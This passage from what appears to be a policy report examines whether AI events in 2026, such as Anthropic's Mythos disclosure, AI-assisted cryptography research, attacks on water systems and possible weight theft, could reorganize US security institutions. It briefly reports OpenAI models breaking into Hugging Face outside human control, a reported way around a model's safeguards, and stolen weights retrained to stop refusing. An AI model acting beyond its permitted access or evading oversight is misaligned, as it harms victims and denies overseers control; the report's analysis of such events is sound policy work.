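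YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a much wider gap in September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". YouGov uses a panel that people can choose to join, and its question sets a higher bar than Pew's, so the difference does not prove that the parties moved apart over the summer. The parties may share a mild worry about AI but not an intense one.

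Neither party has a strong advantage with voters on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle the issue. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either party. This leaves room for the parties to reach an agreement, but also to blame each other when something goes wrong.

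### Fear and anger

Frightened and angry people want different things from their government. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports an experiment that Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran with 973 Americans in November 2001. Some participants wrote about what made them afraid after the 11 September attacks and saw news about anthrax in the mail. Others wrote about what made them angry and saw news about people abroad celebrating the attacks. Fear made participants expect more danger and plan more precautions, and anger did the opposite. Angry participants were also more supportive of deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fearful participants were more supportive of building stronger ties with Muslim countries.

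Leonie Huddy and colleagues found a related pattern in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support for Antiterrorism Policies* (2005), a telephone survey of 1,549 adults. Most Americans thought another attack was likely, and those who felt this most strongly tended to want retaliation. The smaller number who were personally anxious, with symptoms such as trouble sleeping, were less supportive of military action and more inclined to keep the country out of foreign affairs. A survey cannot prove that anxiety caused these views, but Lerner's experiment makes that more plausible.

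Psychologists associate anger with certainty about who did wrong, and fear with uncertainty and a lack of control. A deadly attack by a foreign state would therefore tend to produce anger, as it did in the cyberattack experiments of Shandler and colleagues, and the public would probably favour bodies that can strike back. An AI system that behaved in ways its developers could not explain would be more likely to produce fear, and the public would probably favour inspections and limits. Most real events would produce some of both, and politicians could strengthen anger by talking about the culprit or fear by talking about the technology.

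### Whether public fear is necessary

The argument that reorganization requires public fear is that Congress rarely moves powers between agencies unless voters demand action. Sputnik is weaker evidence for this than its reputation suggests. In *The Beginning of the Space Age and American Public Opinion*, Donald Michael (1960) reviewed surveys from the months after the launch and found that ordinary Americans were much calmer than the press and many politicians claimed. Alarm was greatest among people who made policy or wrote about it. They said the public was afraid, and the belief that it was may have influenced Congress almost as much as real panic would have.

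Officials can also act on alarm that the public does not share, as some did over Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. If leaders of both parties were frightened themselves, the existing general worry about AI might be enough for them to create even a new statutory body.

Public fear also does not guarantee reform, as the response to COVID-19 showed, and it can fade quickly. Abraham and colleagues found that media attention rose sharply after deaths involving self-driving cars but soon fell.

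Public fear probably matters most when officials disagree, because it makes doing nothing politically riskier. To have that effect, it has to spread among the supporters of whoever is in power. Under a Republican president, an AI incident that terrified Democrats but left most Republicans unmoved could lead to weeks of hearings and no new law.

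## A capability leap disclosed by a domestic laboratory

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it considered too dangerous for general release. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who knows about a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start.

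Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven other organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026). By June it had extended the programme to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026).

The announcement is the best-documented test so far of whether an AI event can reorganize security institutions. The government responded with a series of actions whose dates are known, and it published the texts of the most important ones. It responded even though nobody had attacked the United States and the model belonged to an American company.

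### Eight weeks to an executive order

Much of what outsiders know about the administration's internal reaction comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) retold in September. A senior official described Mythos to the Journal as a "red flashing light", and officials held urgent calls around the clock for days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-enabled attacks could destabilize the banks.

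By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new AI models before they reached the market. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to block them.

The first attempt at an order failed. According to the Journal, Trump's adviser David Sacks persuaded him at the last minute to drop a draft that would have subjected models to extended review. This angered Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who then pushed for a weaker version. Your AI Reference (2026), a small reference site, reports that the draft had allowed 90 days for the review. Citing the Council on Foreign Relations, it attributes the decision to drop the draft to fears that such a long review would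 make American companies less competitive with China.

Trump signed the weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with "other trusted partners". If a company staged a launch as Anthropic did with Mythos, officials could examine the model before the first outside companies received it.

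The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which government and industry would look for software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. Participation is voluntary. The section on frontier models states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

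On 5 June Trump signed a second document, on the use of AI by the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum and required agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available to their staff "without delay". The tasks it set, most of them due within 90 or 120 days, included an updated policy on autonomous weapons, a plan for high-security computing centres and a reserve of outside AI experts.

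The Commerce Department took the most forceful step a week later, on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites the Journal's finding that a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the directive. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the problem narrow and no worse than the risks of models already on sale. The department lifted the directive on 30 June.

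While the directive was in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

The table places each step on the four-step scale of official reactions.

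| Date in 2026 | Action | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump drops the draft order on extended review | None |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Order to existing agencies |
| 5 June | NSPM-11 | Order to existing agencies |
| 12 June | Export directive on two Anthropic models | None. The Commerce Department used an existing power against one company |
| Late June | Request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None |
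| 30 June | End of the export directive | None |
| 14 July | Launch of the clearinghouse | Closest to a temporary task force |

The NSA's new role is the hardest item to classify. It would be a small reorganization if the NSA had taken over the work of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, because that would be a transfer of powers. CAISI had been evaluating AI models since the Biden administration. The June order gave it no role, and while the White House was drafting the order, CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements, according to Axios. The Standing, a little-known site, reported in *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) that officials had also stopped CAISI from publishing its results.

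But CAISI remained active. In July it published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with British testers, so any ban on publishing was incomplete. The NSA can designate models, but a designation does not oblige a company to do anything. The order is better described as giving the NSA a new task than as taking one from CAISI.

The export directive had a far greater immediate effect than the order or the memorandum, although it does not register on the scale. The June order barred the use of its provisions to license models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could already force a model off the market under export law. A government with such powers has less need to reorganize in an emergency, though it may use them erratically. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the directive "baffling" because the same administration had been willing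 to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China.

### How much of this Mythos caused

Trump would probably not have issued Executive Order 14409 in June without Mythos. He had revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and his administration had since dismissed many AI safety measures. The new order's test for a covered model concerns only cyber capabilities, which were why Anthropic had withheld Mythos. The officials who described their alarm to the Journal also said Mythos had caused it.

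Some evidence suggests that the policy was already on its way. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cited a source who said that an AI security framework had been in the works before Mythos. However, that framework would have had the Pentagon test models that federal, state and local governments planned to use, whereas the June order concerned early access to models that companies planned to release to others. Biden's order is a better precedent, because it asked developers to share the results of their own safety tests before a release. As Kingdon's theory would predict, a solution was available before the problem became urgent, although this administration had previously rejected it.

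The link between Mythos and NSPM-11 is much weaker. The memorandum names neither Mythos nor Anthropic, and the Pentagon's dispute with the company began before the model was announced. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) recounts that in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its technology for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It was then the only company whose AI the Pentagon could use on classified systems, so the government had no ready substitute. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that American firms rarely receive.

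Several passages in the memorandum address this kind of dispute. They require agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it without the government's approval. They tell agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. They also criticize earlier administrations for depending on single suppliers. These passages have little to do with software flaws. A provision on helping companies protect their models from theft is more relevant to Mythos. The alarm over Mythos may have helped to get the document finished, but the Pentagon already had its own reasons for wanting it.

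The government also wanted to use Mythos. Federal agencies were banned from using Anthropic's products when the model appeared, and Axios reported that the White House was looking for ways around the ban. The June measures reflect officials' concerns about both what attackers might do with such a model and being left without it themselves.

From mid-July, the effect of Mythos can no longer be separated from that of other events. According to the Journal, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models deepened officials' fears about systems operating outside human control. By August, OpenAI and other developers had models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos, Defense One (2026) reported. The capability was real, and the fact that others soon matched it weakens the suspicion that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, had blamed the June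 directive on the "fear mongering" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who plainly wanted new rules and had called for mandatory outside testing of AI models two days before the directive arrived.

### What agencies have done since June

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026), twelve days after the order's deadline for forming it. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security run it with companies that choose to take part. According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports of flaws and deciding which were most urgent. It works under "existing authorities and resources", so the departments could end it as easily as they set it up.

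The voluntary framework for testing models also exists, but the public knows little about it. Officials told Axios on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but did not disclose the framework's contents or start date (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would receive the details. Even they could not photograph or scan the document when the White House presented it.

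People who attended the meetings described parts of the framework. It covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios. It excludes open models, which include many of China's best. Axios reported in September that the framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents caused by their unreleased models. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unannounced OpenAI model, was such an incident.

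On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gave no new power to any government body.

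Practice may be stricter than the published documents suggest. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the voluntary system works partly like licensing, even though the June order disclaims any authority for licensing. But the practice rests on private requests and could end when the officials who make them leave, so it is not a reorganization.

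The NSA's access to Mythos shows how informal these arrangements can be. In June its red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, lost access to the model, according to an official whom Defense One cites second-hand. The president had just chosen the NSA to judge the most dangerous models, but its red teams had been relying on one company's access programme, Project Glasswing, for permission to use Mythos.

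### How Mythos scores on the five features

Capabilities had been rising for years, but Mythos was sudden because Anthropic revealed it on a single day, and the round-the-clock calls suggest that it surprised senior officials. Its capabilities were also visible, though mainly to those officials and the companies with access. Everyone else had to rely on descriptions, because Anthropic could not publish details of the flaws until they were fixed.

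No foreign adversary was responsible for the event. The Journal reports that White House teams studied how hostile governments might use such technology against power grids and water systems, but these governments were only possible future attackers.

There was only partly a measurable gap. The United States was ahead of its rivals, unlike after Sputnik. The worrying gap was between how fast a model could find flaws and how fast people could fix them, and no familiar number measured it. The NSA's benchmarks might eventually provide one, but they are classified, so politicians could not campaign on that number as Kennedy did on the missile gap.

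Public fear was low as well. Mythos did little direct harm to the public, and defenders had the first chance to use it. Quinnipiac's measure of public concern barely changed between March, before the announcement, and September. Mythos was therefore sudden and visible in a limited way, but it had very little of the other three features.

That was enough to produce an executive order within eight weeks, half the time it took to create ARPA after Sputnik. But creating ARPA was a much larger step, so the comparison shows only that officials can respond quickly when they do not have to move powers or money. The Mythos episode has not produced a transfer or a new statute, which is roughly what its score would predict.

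The lack of an enemy, the lack of victims, and the administration's dislike of regulation could each explain the limited response, and one case is not enough to tell which mattered. Anthropic's precautions may also have contributed, since restricting the model and helping defenders dealt with part of the problem before Congress had to consider it. A laboratory that released a similar model carelessly might cause harm, and with it a larger political reaction.

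### What this means for theories that require an adversary

The Mythos case shows that Washington can act quickly on a security problem without a foreign enemy. The president signed an order, and the Commerce Department took two commercial models out of use, in response to what American companies had built.

Officials were thinking about hackers and foreign governments throughout, so someone could still argue that an adversary is necessary. But if imagined adversaries count, the theory rules out hardly any events, because almost any security problem involves somebody who might exploit it. A narrower version of the claim is that a transfer of powers or a new statutory body requires a known attacker. The Mythos case is compatible with that version, but the reorganization after Hurricane Katrina is not.

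Rivalry with China also worked against stronger institutions in this case. If the account of the May draft is correct, fear of falling behind helped cut the review from 90 days to 30. The Soviet lead after Sputnik was an argument for building new bodies, but rivalry can become an argument against them when the United States is ahead and a new body might slow its companies down.

### The cryptography request

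A second disclosure began privately in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google started telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. One of its fears was that China might steal the results.

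*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that began on 2 December. The public heard about the problem that day, when the NSA called for an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the call, but the NSA and two other government bodies said on the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By Saturday an official was assuring the public that "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

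On 3 December, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research at the NSA's request. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause in the statement, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

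A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) gives the most detail. Its two unnamed sources said that all three companies had paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. On a podcast that weekend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds, but called encryption "a little bit of special case".

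Altman's distinction affects how far the episode generalizes. Codebreaking has been the NSA's job since its creation, so the agency had the staff to understand the discovery and a strong interest in controlling it. No agency has the same claim over most other AI capabilities. For example, a laboratory that found a new way for AI systems to manipulate people would have no obvious agency to notify.

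The two disclosures also reached officials and the public in a different order. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly, and the government responded with a voluntary scheme. The cryptography findings stayed secret for months, during which officials reportedly got three companies to stop an entire line of research. Secrecy seems to have made it easier for officials to make a strong request, since there was no public argument over it. It also gave them a reason to calm the public once the news came out, whereas a government that wanted a new law might have used the alarm to pass one.

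A reorganization could still follow. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally guarded against the spread of American cryptography, so binding rules enforced by the NSA could in effect transfer powers from Commerce to the NSA.

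In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, and eventually failed. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the new effort to fail too, because foreign companies can do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Many of the companies' researchers are foreigners, who could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. If the NSA gets binding rules despite these obstacles, a discovery by American companies will have shifted security powers without an attack or a foreign lead.

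## An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure or public health

The Mythos announcement alarmed officials because of what attackers might do with such a model. The announcement involved no victims or enemy, but an actual attack could involve both. An attack counts as a candidate trigger here only if AI made a material difference to it and it visibly harmed a service or a population.

Requiring a material difference excludes many attacks that involve AI. Criminals use chatbots for routine tasks, such as translating messages and tidying up code. A gang that has shut down hospitals for years could keep doing so without a chatbot to write its ransom notes. AI would make a material difference if it let a few amateurs shut down forty hospitals in one night, which would normally take a large, experienced team. Requiring visible harm excludes most spying, because victims often learn about it only when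 somebody tells them.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses eight tests to decide whether an incident needs an international response. The first is whether AI was a cause. If it was not, the paper discards the incident without considering how serious it was. Voters and members of Congress usually react to the harm first and ask about AI later, if at all.

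### Cyberattacks since 2015

| Attack | Effect on daily life | AI's role | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 and 2016 | About 230,000 people lost power for a few hours in 2015; a shorter cut near Kyiv in 2016 | None known | A new coordination centre in Ukraine |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States | None known | Orders to pipeline operators, then a reporting law |
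| Espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, 2025 | None that people noticed | Well established | A congressional hearing |
| Mexican government agencies, 2025–26 | Stolen personal records, but no known loss of service | Well established | Hardly any in Washington |
| American water systems, July 2026 | Some boil-water notices, low pressure and flooding | Unconfirmed | Federal warnings and a Senate bill |

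None of these attacks is known to meet both conditions. Investigators have good evidence of AI's role only in the two cases where no service stopped.

The older cases still help to show how much disruption it takes to get officials to act. Hackers locked up Colonial Pipeline's billing systems but never touched the equipment that moves the fuel. The company itself shut down the pipeline, and it paid a ransom of $4.4 million. The attack on the Kyiv substation was technically far more sophisticated and was meant to do lasting damage, but it made little impression outside the security community. For Americans, distance explains some of the difference, but the queues for fuel after the Colonial shutdown probably explain more.

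The Transportation Security Administration had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, but it followed its May 2021 reporting order with mandatory protections that July. In March 2022 a new law required companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, starting once CISA had written the detailed rules. The law gave CISA a lasting new power, which is the closest any attack in the table came to reorganizing American security, but it didn't create a new agency or take work away from another one. The Colonial Pipeline attack was only part of the reason for the law, which passed less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when American officials feared Russian cyberattacks on the United States.

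In June 2016, six months after the first blackout, Ukraine's president set up a national centre to coordinate cyber defence. A power cut of a few hours would not normally lead to a new national body, but Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces, and the war may have been as much a reason for the centre as the blackout was.

In the two recent cases, the evidence of AI's role came from Anthropic's own records, where it found the espionage campaign, and from what the attackers left behind in Mexico. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Dragos analysed 350 files and other traces from the intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey area, and that the vast majority were AI-written malicious scripts. The attackers failed to get the access they wanted, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* (2026). If they had succeeded and cut off the water, this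 would probably have been the first attack to meet both conditions.

### The water attacks of July 2026

On the night of 26 July 2026, hackers began a coordinated attack on the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026) reports that water still came out of the taps the next morning. In one town, the treatment plant shut down and only the water tower kept the supply going, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026).

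The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. By early August, at least a dozen states had reported attacks on water systems, according to sources cited in CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). CISA later said that hackers had targeted more than 100 systems in July but that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Some people had to boil their water, but few Americans outside the affected towns would have noticed the attacks.

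The Minnesota attack did not unite the parties, even though officials suspected Iran within days and the United States had been at war with Iran since February. In April, four federal agencies had jointly warned that hackers linked to Iran were disrupting water systems (EPA, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reports that intelligence officials said Iran was probably behind the attack but had not reached a definite conclusion. It also reports that President Trump dismissed the idea and blamed Minnesota's government, which he called "grossly incompetent", while the state's Democratic governor, Tim Walz, blamed Iran and accused Trump of knowing who was responsible.

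The role of AI is even less certain. The hackers used simple methods, and many of the systems had weak passwords or none. Dana Simberkoff, an executive at the software company AvePoint, told SecureWorld that AI helps attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but that "the vulnerabilities were already there". Even if investigators find that the hackers used AI, that would not show that it made a material difference, because people without AI could also have got into such poorly protected systems.

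The known federal response consisted mainly of warnings and advice to utilities, which fall below the lowest step on the scale of official reactions. The attacks also drew attention to an existing proposal to regulate water utilities' cybersecurity, but its old opponents remained. On 10 August two Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set cybersecurity standards for the utilities, which Republicans and the industry have long opposed, according to Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*. The Biden administration had tried to require security audits in 2023, but the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew the requirement after three states and some industry groups sued. Even the mayor of Braham, one of the Minnesota towns that hackers hit, complained mainly about states that order upgrades without paying for them.

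### A week of outages without an attacker

A series of technical failures between 12 and 17 November 2026 disrupted far more lives than the water attacks. Microsoft 365 was down for almost 24 hours. On 13 November, a communications failure halted air travel across the United States, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) gives both figures. Transactions failed at JPMorgan Chase the following Monday, and on Tuesday the NSA's internal network crashed and Apple had an outage.

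Many people suspected an attack. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) quotes an internet analyst who called the reaction "hysteria". In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), a man who makes political videos said that seeing the failures together gave people "a sense of helplessness", which is close to what Slovic meant by dread. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them.

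AI had at most an indirect role. AI tools, including Mythos, have found so many software flaws that organizations are rushing to install patches, and a hurried patch can break something else. Bank executives and the NSA told Congress that rushed patching explained the outages. But *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine incidents from that week and notes that only the NSA's had been explicitly tied to patching. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. The remaining evidence is too weak to call the week an AI event, even an accidental one.

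Officials responded by reassuring the public, briefing Congress and fixing the faults. The aviation agency also paused its installation of new routers, according to McMillan. No task force or transfer of powers had followed by early December, although three weeks is too short to rule out either. The outages were sudden, visible and frightening, but without a culprit, each organization could treat its own failure as a technical problem.

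The same week also suggests that a real attack could be hard to recognize. McMillan reports that constant AI-driven repairs have made it difficult to tell a security threat from an ordinary update. An attack during a similar run of failures might look like another faulty update, and officials who had promptly ruled out an attacker would have to retract that conclusion.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

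A pandemic started deliberately with AI's help could do far more harm than any of these cyberattacks, and few events would arouse more dread. Participants at a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research identified biological risk as a central national security concern. Several warned that better AI could let non-experts do bioweapons work that once required long training, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026).

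The source of a biological attack would be much harder to prove than the source of a cyberattack. Scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza began. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and killed 68 people within six weeks, according to Ortega (2025), *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. That outbreak was local and near a known laboratory, whereas a pandemic could start anywhere, and infected travellers might carry it to several countries before doctors noticed.

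Even if investigators established that somebody had released the disease on purpose, they would still have to show that AI had helped. A pathogen designed with AI may carry no sign of it. As with a cyberattack, the best evidence would be a company's records or a suspect's computer. Gomez and colleagues considered an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, but discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. In a pandemic, investigators could likewise be unable to show that AI had helped for years, while people were dying from the disease.

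But a government can reorganize its biological defences without that proof, as the law passed after the anthrax letters shows. COVID-19 killed far more people but led to little lasting reform. Coming so soon after 11 September probably made the letters more likely to prompt reform, but they were also obviously deliberate, and this may matter more than the number of deaths. If people believed from the start that somebody had released a disease on purpose, the response might look more like the one in 2002. The new powers would then go to health and biodefence agencies, and an AI safety body might gain nothing.

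### How the warning-shot researchers grade both attacks

The researchers graded both kinds of attack on seven of their eight criteria for a warning shot. They left out the availability of a policy response because it depends little on the type of event. The table summarizes their reasoning.

| Criterion | Cyberattack on infrastructure | AI-caused pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, since similar attacks have already happened | Plausible, since safeguards are imperfect |
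| Timely | No particular doubt | Doubtful, because coping with the disease could leave little time to govern AI |
| Visceral | A fairly easy pass | Strong |
| Sudden | Doubtful, because people may get used to such attacks | Strong |
| Unexpected | Weak, unless the harm or AI's contribution is surprisingly large | Strong |
| Attributed to AI | Fairly promising | Weak |
| Producing backlash | Weak, because people would want AI for defence | Weak, for the same reason |

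Their view of attribution in cyberattacks looks too optimistic, and "uncertain" would be a fairer grade. They think it practically certain that the next attack on critical infrastructure will involve AI, and that investigators could detect this relatively easily. AI's role in the water attacks, the obvious test of this view, remains unconfirmed. In the two cases with good evidence, investigators had records or files that a careful attacker using an open-weight model would not leave behind.

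Requiring that an event surprise experts may be too strict. Specialists had warned for years about attacks on infrastructure before the one on Colonial Pipeline, yet officials still replaced voluntary guidelines with orders within weeks. Repeated warnings also preceded the attacks on water systems, but little changed afterward. The two cases differ more in how much people suffered than in how surprised the experts were.

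The lack of backlash matters less here because a reorganization can come from a demand for better defences. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how such a demand might arise after a terrorist used AI to create a biological weapon. AI companies could argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must be allowed to hurry to develop a better system for pandemic defence. Officials could use a similar argument to justify giving an agency new powers.

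Weak evidence of AI's role in a pandemic would make new limits on AI harder to pass, but it would not prevent Congress from reorganizing biodefence. The concern about timing is stronger, because COVID-19 took so much attention away from preparing for the next pandemic.

### What could move a government beyond orders

The Colonial Pipeline attack suggests that about a week of shortages in several states, without any deaths, is enough for the government to issue orders to industry, and can contribute to a law that strengthens an existing agency. Larger reorganizations followed much worse events. Nearly 3,000 people died on 11 September, and Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand before Congress rebuilt the Federal Emergency Management Agency. No case in between shows where the threshold lies. A reasonable guess is that a cyberattack would have to kill hundreds of people, or cut off power,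 water or payments for millions of people for weeks, before Congress created a major new body in response. A smaller attack might be enough if the country was already frightened, as it was when the anthrax letters arrived.

The speed of attribution matters because public attention fades. The FBI named the gang behind the Colonial Pipeline attack in three days, but a month after the water attacks the culprit was still uncertain, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* (2026). The experiments on blame suggest that the public does not need certainty, but the water attacks lacked a suspect whom leaders of both parties accepted. After a deadly attack, agreement on a suspect within two or three weeks would probably be soon enough, because Congress could then write a bill while hearings were still in the news.

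The finding that AI made a material difference would have to come early to affect the reorganization. If officials blamed a foreign state in the first week but established AI's role only in the third month, Congress might already have given the new powers to the military or to CISA. Supporters of a new AI body would then have to restart their campaign as the public was losing interest.

Ortega proposes a law requiring AI companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident that weakens their case that a model is safe for national security. By comparison, Anthropic told the public about the espionage campaign two months after detecting it. Such a law could help most in a pandemic, where the relevant conversations with a model might be the only early evidence that AI was involved, but it would still depend on companies recognizing those conversations.

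## Theft of model weights by a foreign state

Unlike an attack on a water system, the theft of an AI model does not interrupt a service that people use. A trained model consists of its weights, a huge set of numbers stored in files, and a thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place. The owner can keep selling the model and loses only the advantage of being its sole holder, while the thief gains a system that may have cost billions of dollars to develop.

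A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and the company can't see what it is used for. But the thief still needs many advanced chips to run the model on a large scale. The best AI model is usually unremarkable a year later, so a stolen one ages faster than a bomb design stolen in 1945, which was still valuable in 1949.

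A state could also acquire American AI capabilities by stealing methods or by distillation.

| What the state takes | What it gains | What it still lacks | Known or alleged case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished model with all its abilities | The knowledge of how to build the next one | Rumours, but no public confirmation |
| Methods | Designs, training techniques and data-centre know-how | A model, which it must still pay to train | Linwei Ding's theft from Google |
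| Outputs, for distillation | Some of the model's abilities | The weights, and any abilities that the answers don't reveal | American accusations against six Chinese companies |

In April 2026, Mahmood told a House committee that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier model weights (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and took this rumour from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. If it is true, it shows that a theft changes little when nobody can prove it.

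### From a copied file to a public shock

A theft of model weights becomes a shock only if someone detects it, the victim or the government discloses it, officials blame a state, and a visible consequence follows. If each condition were met half the time, independently of the others, only one theft in sixteen would meet all four. Nobody knows the real odds, but each condition has gone unmet in similar cases.

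Theft of weights is difficult to detect because a skilled intruder can copy them without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek points out. Companies can miss even clumsy intruders. In early 2026 a few contractors used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, though they took no weights, and the way in stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and closed it within hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A state's spies would presumably be more careful than the contractors were.

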